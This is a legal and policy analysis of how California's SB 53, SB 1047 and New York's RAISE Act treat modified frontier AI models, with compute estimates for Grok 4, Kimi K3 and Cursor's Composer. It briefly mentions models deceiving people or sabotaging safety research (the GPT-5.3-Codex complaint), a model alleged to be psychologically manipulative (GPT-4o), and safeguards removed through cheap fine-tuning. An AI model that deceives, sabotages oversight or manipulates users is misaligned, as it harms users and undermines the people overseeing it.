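The legislature let large developers work out when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but each must describe in its published framework how it decides. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to publish a framework, so it has no stated test to follow.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a fairly clear test. Before releasing a later version of a model, Google considers whether both of these conditions hold:

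- the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance"
- Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks

If so, Google treats the change as a substantial modification and repeats its full assessment of dangerous capabilities. It checks for changes after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google compares the model with the last version that had a full assessment, so it can't avoid a new one by splitting a large improvement into several small updates.

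Google's test doesn't cover changes that make a model riskier without making it more capable. A version that refused fewer dangerous requests wouldn't meet the first condition, even though more people could use the model's existing abilities to do harm. Google also wrote the test to decide when to repeat its own assessment, and doesn't mention SB 53's report in it. A court might still decide that weakening the safeguards was a substantial modification, because SB 53 doesn't make the company's own test conclusive.

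OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, does not define a substantial modification. Under the framework's rule for models subject to the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI makes the update after a new risk assessment, with no stated deadline, whereas SB 53 requires the report by the time of release.

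OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, partly to see whether the report needs updating. OpenAI could argue that this satisfies SB 53, but it doesn't specify what result would require a new report.

In December, xAI (2025) published a framework that it said complied with SB 53, but the framework contained no test for modified models. Its replacement (xAI, 2026), effective 30 June, has a provision much like OpenAI's, under which releasing an updated model may prompt smaller evaluations, and these may show that a report needs updating. xAI also accepts safety feedback from "downstream modifiers", but still doesn't define a substantial modification.

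In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", without defining the phrase.

The missing definitions in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks could have legal consequences. A large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and a framework that doesn't describe how the company identifies substantial modifications arguably isn't compliant. But the attorney general might have more trouble proving that a particular update needed a report, because the company never committed to a test.

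### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over an updated model under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's promises about safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

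OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

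Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

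The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex did not require deciding whether it was a new model or a substantially modified one, because OpenAI had published a report on it. A large developer must follow its framework for all its frontier models, including those with only minor changes.

If OpenAI's clarification really changed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The act excuses false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework. OpenAI's best defense was therefore that it had read the framework correctly, not just in good faith.

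The same complaint might be harder to make against OpenAI today. It now describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might no longer violate OpenAI's duty to follow its SB 53 framework. OpenAI would still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

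### Releasing a model for others to modify

Publishing a frontier model's weights for others to modify counts as deploying it, so the frontier developer has to publish a report. If the license prohibits removing the safeguards, that restriction presumably belongs in the report as a general condition on use.

The developer has to publish this report only once for each version it releases. If someone discovers six months later that $500 of fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, the developer doesn't have to publish a new report, because it hasn't released a new version. But it can't make misleading statements, so it couldn't keep assuring people that its safeguards were very hard to remove.

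Fine-tuning services are less straightforward. Under a literal reading, a frontier developer that fine-tunes its model for a customer makes a modified frontier model available to a third party. It would need a report if the modification was substantial, even if only one customer could use the model. Most customers' fine-tuning wouldn't meet a test like Google's, but a company that trained a frontier model intensively on a customer's biological data might have difficulty explaining why it didn't need a report.

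### Whether the original developer must test for or prevent a stranger's changes

SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to test altered copies of a model, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk probably covers the dangers they pose. The definition includes risks from a developer's "deployment" of a frontier model, and deployment includes releasing the model for modification. A large developer's framework should therefore address the danger that someone will strip the safeguards from a published model and use it to kill people.

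The developer still chooses the tests and the level of danger that requires action. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. A company could test its model only with the safeguards in place and describe that approach honestly. If it promised in its framework to test the most dangerous version it could produce, a test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, it would have to do so.

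SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model, and New York removed such a prohibition from the RAISE Act. The required section on cybersecurity covers only "unreleased model weights", so companies don't have to explain how they would protect published weights from modification. They must describe how they reduce catastrophic risk, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

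Google's framework illustrates the discretion SB 53 gives developers. If a model reaches one of Google's critical levels for misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, the company must conclude that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must also either protect the weights adequately or decide that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. In judging the remaining risk, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. A court could have decided under SB 1047 that publication posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 leaves that judgment to Google, and the state can challenge it mainly by showing that Google didn't follow its own procedure.

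### When the original developer must report harm

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. Two of the four kinds of incident could easily involve a copy of the model that someone outside the company has modified: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

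SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some harms that SB 1047 covered. The power grid attack in the earlier $500 fine-tuning example did $600 million in damage, which is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Even if the attack had done $2 billion in damage, it would probably fall outside the definition. SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and in the example a person following the model's instructions directs the attack.

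| What a stranger's altered copy does | Critical harm under SB 1047? | Covered by SB 53's catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a person instructions for a grid attack that does $600 million in damage | Yes | No |
| Gives a person instructions for a grid attack that does $2 billion in damage | Yes | Probably not |
| Attacks the grid without human oversight and does $600 million in damage | Yes | No |
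| Attacks the grid without human oversight and does $2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes |
| Gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Probably | Yes |

The table covers only cases where the original model contributed materially and the risk was foreseeable. If a new fine-tuning method that nobody had foreseen led to a disaster, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the definition includes only foreseeable risks. The developer might then not have to report the disaster.

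Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available from another source. SB 1047 required only that this source not be a covered model or a derivative of one, but SB 53 excludes every foundation model, however small, as a source.

A single injury is enough to make an unauthorized modification reportable, but it can be hard to decide whether a stranger's modification was unauthorized. If the license allows any modification, it probably wasn't. If the license prohibits removing the safeguards and the stranger removes them anyway, the developer may have to report any resulting injury. A developer with a stricter license could therefore have more to report than one whose license allows any modification.

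A developer might also argue that an altered copy is no longer one of "its" frontier models. That argument is fairly weak after a small fine-tune, since the developer did nearly all the training. It is stronger if another company has heavily retrained the model and released it under a new name.

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and the law doesn't require anyone to monitor downloaded copies. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". If someone else removes a model's safeguards and posts the altered copy online, the original developer therefore has nothing to report until the copy causes harm.

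### What the state can punish

SB 53 authorizes civil penalties against a large frontier developer for four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or submitting a required document, or producing one that doesn't comply with the act
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not following its own framework

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company that skips a promised test has broken the law even if its model never hurts anyone.

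Suppose a large developer finds that a $500 fine-tune lets its model give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its framework still allows the release, and it publishes the weights with an honest summary of the danger. A stranger then fine-tunes the model and uses it to kill 60 people, and the company reports the deaths on time. The company has apparently complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, it would very likely have violated its duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and the attorney general could have sought damages as well as a penalty.

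The company in this example would have had to publish an unusually permissive framework. SB 53 relies on companies' reluctance to do that. Some will instead write vague commitments, which are less embarrassing and harder to enforce. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit of each developer's compliance, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex. Under SB 53, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and disclose how much they were involved.

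New York's law also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid a fee, as Cooley explains. The law covers models that operate even partly in New York, which presumably includes an altered copy on a New Yorker's computer. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and few of those who modify models are frontier developers.

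### What negligence and product liability may add

SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, and the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so victims keep their claims under older law.

In a negligence case, a victim would have to show that the original developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. The main obstacle would be the courts' reluctance to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. A victim would be most likely to overcome it if the developer had published the weights knowing that the model could help with biological weapons.

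Either side in a lawsuit could use SB 53's disclosures as evidence. A published risk assessment may show that the company knew what cheap fine-tuning could do, and its framework may show which precautions it considered sensible. The company could cite its compliance as evidence of care, but following a statute doesn't usually prove that a defendant was careful enough. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so victims couldn't use that law to get them from the state, though they might obtain the company's own records during the lawsuit.

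A developer's violation of SB 53 could also help a victim sue. California law sometimes presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. The victim would still have to show that the violation caused the injury. For example, listing the languages a model supports wouldn't have prevented a terrorist attack, but running a test the developer had promised might have revealed the danger before it published the weights.

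A victim might also sue under product liability law, which can apply even to a careful manufacturer. Courts have not settled whether a file of model weights is a product, particularly if the developer gives it away. If it is, a victim could argue that safeguards removable for a few dollars are a design defect. The developer would answer that the stranger had altered the product.

A manufacturer's liability for an altered product may depend on the state. In California, an alteration generally protects the manufacturer only if it was too unusual to foresee, and developers of open-weight models know that people remove safeguards. New York law has been more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the state's highest court held that a manufacturer was not liable for an injury that resulted after an employer cut a hole in a molding machine's safety gate. But in *Liriano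 v. Hobart* (1998), after someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger.

A warning that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards might help a hospital that didn't realize this. It would not stop someone who removed the safeguards on purpose, so a victim of a deliberate attack would find it hard to argue that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

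People are already suing AI companies under ordinary law. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California state courts, including wrongful death claims, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They allege that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. OpenAI itself controlled the model and offered it to the public, so a ruling might clarify how carefully a developer must test its own product, but it wouldn't decide who is liable when a stranger has modified the model.

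## Which modified models of 2025 and 2026 reach the thresholds

A company that retrains its own model can pass 10^26 operations fairly easily, but outsiders who modify open-weight models usually stay far below that. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, retrained a Chinese open-weight model unusually heavily, yet the total is only about 4 × 10^25 operations, including the base model's training. Companies rarely publish their totals, so most of these figures are outside estimates or come from the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Some could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

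### How much computing comes after pre-training

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for all later training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computing goes into AI models. Developers then found ways to teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which made it worthwhile to use much more computing after pre-training.

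Epoch AI illustrates the change with rough costs. A company might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, it could get about the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. Later training rises from 1 percent to 9 percent of the total, although the company spends no more on it.

OpenAI seems to have done something similar with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could increase later training tenfold every four months. At that pace, later training that started at 1 percent of pre-training would match it in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected such growth to last not much more than another year,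 because later training would soon use much of the whole budget.

Figures for 2026 are scarce. Cursor has said later training made up about three-quarters of the computing for one of its models and 85 percent for the next. But Cursor started from another company's finished model, so these shares are weak evidence about companies that do their own pre-training.

The share determines how often the counting clause in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act changes the result. The clause matters only if a model's pre-training took no more than 10^26 operations but its total is higher. For a given share of later training, the pre-training must exceed:

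(1 − share of later training) × 10^26

| Later training as a share of the total | Pre-training totals for which the clause matters |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 9% | 9.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 85% | 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 |

The clause would have affected almost no models at the share of total compute that training after pre-training typically used in early 2024. If this later training makes up half the total, the clause can affect any model pre-trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations.

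Some leading closed models may have been below the threshold even when all their training is counted. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The Assembly privacy committee had estimated that the most advanced models of 2024 used roughly 10^25 operations. Even if GPT-4 used three times that, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would each have used less than 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

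### Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, had a great deal of reinforcement learning. xAI said it used ten times as much computing for this as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Epoch AI estimates a total of about 5 × 10^26 operations, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Epoch AI also estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices. That works out to 98 cents per 10^18 operations. Epoch AI warns that its estimates are significantly uncertain because it relied largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

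Both estimates can be right only if xAI used its chips very efficiently. Dividing 5 × 10^26 operations by 246 million hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, about 57 percent of an H100's peak in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of the peak in pre-training and only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks.

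If xAI divided its chip hours equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the total at the middle of both ranges would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, with only a third from reinforcement learning. At the bottom of both ranges, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. Grok 4 very probably exceeds the threshold, but perhaps by less than the usual estimate suggests.

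A statement that reinforcement learning took "half the compute" may refer to chip hours. The laws count operations, and half of the chip hours may be much less than half of the operations.

On Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 meets the definitions in all four texts: SB 1047's final version, SB 53, the original RAISE Act and the amended one. The original RAISE Act is ambiguous about what the "final training run" covers, but Grok 4 would qualify even if the phrase meant only the reinforcement learning, because half of $490 million is well above $100 million.

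### Kimi K3 and other open-weight base models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about 104 billion of them are active for each token, so the estimate uses that number.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent review, gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. The table below assumes 30 trillion training tokens for each model. The last column doesn't depend on that assumption.

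| Model | Active parameters | Operations for 30 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 521 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 8.8 × 10^24 | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 160 trillion |

Kimi K3 would need more than five times the assumed amount of text to pass the threshold through pre-training alone. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't make up the difference. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments for practicing tasks) for training and evaluation. Writing a token and learning from it takes about 8 operations per active parameter, so adding the missing 8.1 × 10^25 operations would take about 97 trillion tokens, or 1.9 million per sandbox. That is nearly twice what fits into the model's million-token context window. Moonshot may also have trained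 the model on tasks that didn't use sandboxes, but it would have needed an enormous number of them.

K3 therefore probably falls outside the 10^26-operation definitions in all four texts, so a company that fine-tuned it would not have been modifying a covered model under SB 1047.

K3 may still be close to the closed models in ability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. Kimi claims in its announcement of K3 that changes in design and training made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing into ability. If that is right, K2's methods would have needed nearly 5 × 10^25 operations to match K3, but only the 1.9 × 10^25 that K3 used count toward the laws' thresholds.

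### Cursor's Composer

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing and editing software, without mentioning that it was built from Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Outsiders can't calculate a modified model's total training compute without knowing its base model.

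The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two main stages. The team first continued K2.5's pre-training on a large amount of data, mostly code. It then had the model attempt programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and used reinforcement learning to favor the better solutions. The report gives no total for operations, but a Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. If K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, the sum is:

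5.8 × 10^24 / 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 operations

Cursor's own part would be about 1.7 × 10^25. In May, the company released Composer 2.5 and said that 85 percent of the computing budget had gone to further training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's training of the base, the total is:

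5.8 × 10^24 / 0.15 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 used about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Cursor started from the original K2.5 weights, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, so Composer 2's training doesn't count toward the total.

elie's social-media post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (2026) implies a higher figure. It compares Composer 2.5's budget to training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. One person's post is weak evidence, but even this estimate is below the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold with the same 85 percent share, Moonshot would have had to train the base on about 78 trillion tokens.

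The estimates could also be too high. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, so if Cursor calculated its share from chip hours or costs, it might have used only half as many operations as estimated.

Composer 2.5 is therefore not a frontier model under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, and Cursor doesn't become a frontier developer by making it. The dispute over whether to count the base model's computing doesn't affect this result, because even the combined total is below 10^26 operations. If the total did pass 10^26, Cursor might still argue that a model it calls "specialized" isn't a foundation model, but that would be doubtful, since Composer can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

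Cursor's further training of K2.5 could have passed both of SB 1047's fine-tuning thresholds. It used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $33 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. The true cost may have been lower, because Cursor did much of the work in cheaper 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. But the training would not have made Cursor a developer under SB 1047, because K2.5 was not a covered model. If it had been, the same training could have made Cursor responsible for the resulting model.

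Cursor also shared the work with Fireworks AI, which ran the model while it wrote its attempts. Moonshot confirmed in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. If the total were closer to the threshold, lawyers might argue over whether Cursor or Fireworks had "used" that computing. Cursor seems the better answer because it directed the training and chose what the model learned.

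On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2, the product of further training, scored 61.3 percent, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 against the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for K2.5. Cursor trained Composer for its own product, so CursorBench probably favors Composer 2. Still, a modifier evidently brought an open-weight model close to the leading closed ones in one field without coming near 10^26 operations.

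### Kimi K2.5 as a distilled model

Kimi K2.5 is also a possible test case for New York's deleted distillation clause, if Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distilling Claude, but the accusation doesn't establish which Kimi model, if any, was trained on Claude's answers.

At $1 per 10^18 operations, training K2.5 cost about $5.8 million, slightly above the clause's minimum of $5 million. If the price was below about 87 cents per 10^18 operations, the clause didn't apply. The clause also required that training the teacher model took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, and Anthropic's figures are not public.

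K2.5 also had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". Cursor's researchers think it is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, but that is only a guess. On CursorBench, K2.5 scored 36.0, far behind the 48.4 of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the companies' own figures are much closer, at 73.0 for K2.5 and 76.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A court could have found the two models' capabilities similar or not, depending on which test it chose.

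Even then, Moonshot would have had duties only if it also met the act's $100 million spending test. K2.5's total is too small for the other three texts to cover it.

Engineers also use the word "distillation" for methods that New York's definition left out. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine specialized teacher models and distilled them into one general model. The teachers were presumably about the same size as the student, so the clause would not have applied. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a form of distillation in which the teacher was the same model with a hint added to its instructions, so the teacher was no larger than the student.

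### Small fine-tunes, and whether an open-weight model passes 10^26

Most fine-tuning is much smaller than Cursor's. In one preliminary experiment, for example, Cursor's researchers retrained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion active parameters, to see whether more training on code led to better results from reinforcement learning. A university laboratory that tried something similar with 10 billion tokens would use:

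6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^20 operations

At $1 per 10^18 operations, that costs $180. Even if the base model took 30 trillion tokens to train, the combined total is about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, so the laboratory has no duties under any of the four texts.

The result would be less certain if the laboratory fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 3 may be such a model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that when xAI released Grok 2 in August 2025, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026, but it is unclear whether xAI has since published the weights.

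TechBriefly reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 200,000 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks, at a cost of about $139 million if each chip hour cost $2. Leading models normally take much longer than two weeks to train, so Grok 3 would very likely have been a covered model under SB 1047.

If xAI hasn't published Grok 3's weights and no other open-weight model exceeds the threshold, SB 1047's derivative rules would so far have applied only to closed models, including copies that a developer fine-tuned for its customers. The most disputed part of the bill, the original developer's responsibility for copies that strangers download, would not yet have applied to anyone.

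If xAI has published Grok 3, the rules would matter even for a $180 fine-tune of it. SB 1047 would have required xAI to take reasonable care over the fine-tuned copy, at least on the sponsors' reading of the definition of a derivative. Under SB 53, the status of the laboratory that did the fine-tuning would depend on whose computing counts toward the threshold.

### Results under the four texts

The table treats each text as if it had applied when the company released the model. "No" means that the model is not a covered model, a frontier model, or a derivative of a covered model.

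| Model | Estimated total operations | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Covered model | Frontier model | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No, unless distilled from a frontier model | No |
| Composer 2.5 | 4 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5, if distilled from Claude | 6 × 10^24 | No | No | Unsettled | No |
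| Small fine-tune of Qwen3-Coder | 5 × 10^23 | No | No | No | No |
| Small fine-tune of Grok 3, if its weights are public | Over 10^26 | Derivative on the sponsors' reading; neither on the literal one | Frontier model; modifier's status unsettled | Unsettled, but a small modifier has no duties | Frontier model; modifier's status unsettled outside exempt universities |

These results could change quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If open-weight models grew at that rate from Kimi K3's estimated total, one would reach roughly 10^26 operations in 2027. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 notable models, open and closed, would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 would by 2030.

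Cursor itself will probably pass the threshold sooner. It is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing as Composer 2.5. On the lower estimate for Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10^26 operations. Even if the companies split this evenly and each counts only its own share, both will have used more than 10^26 operations.
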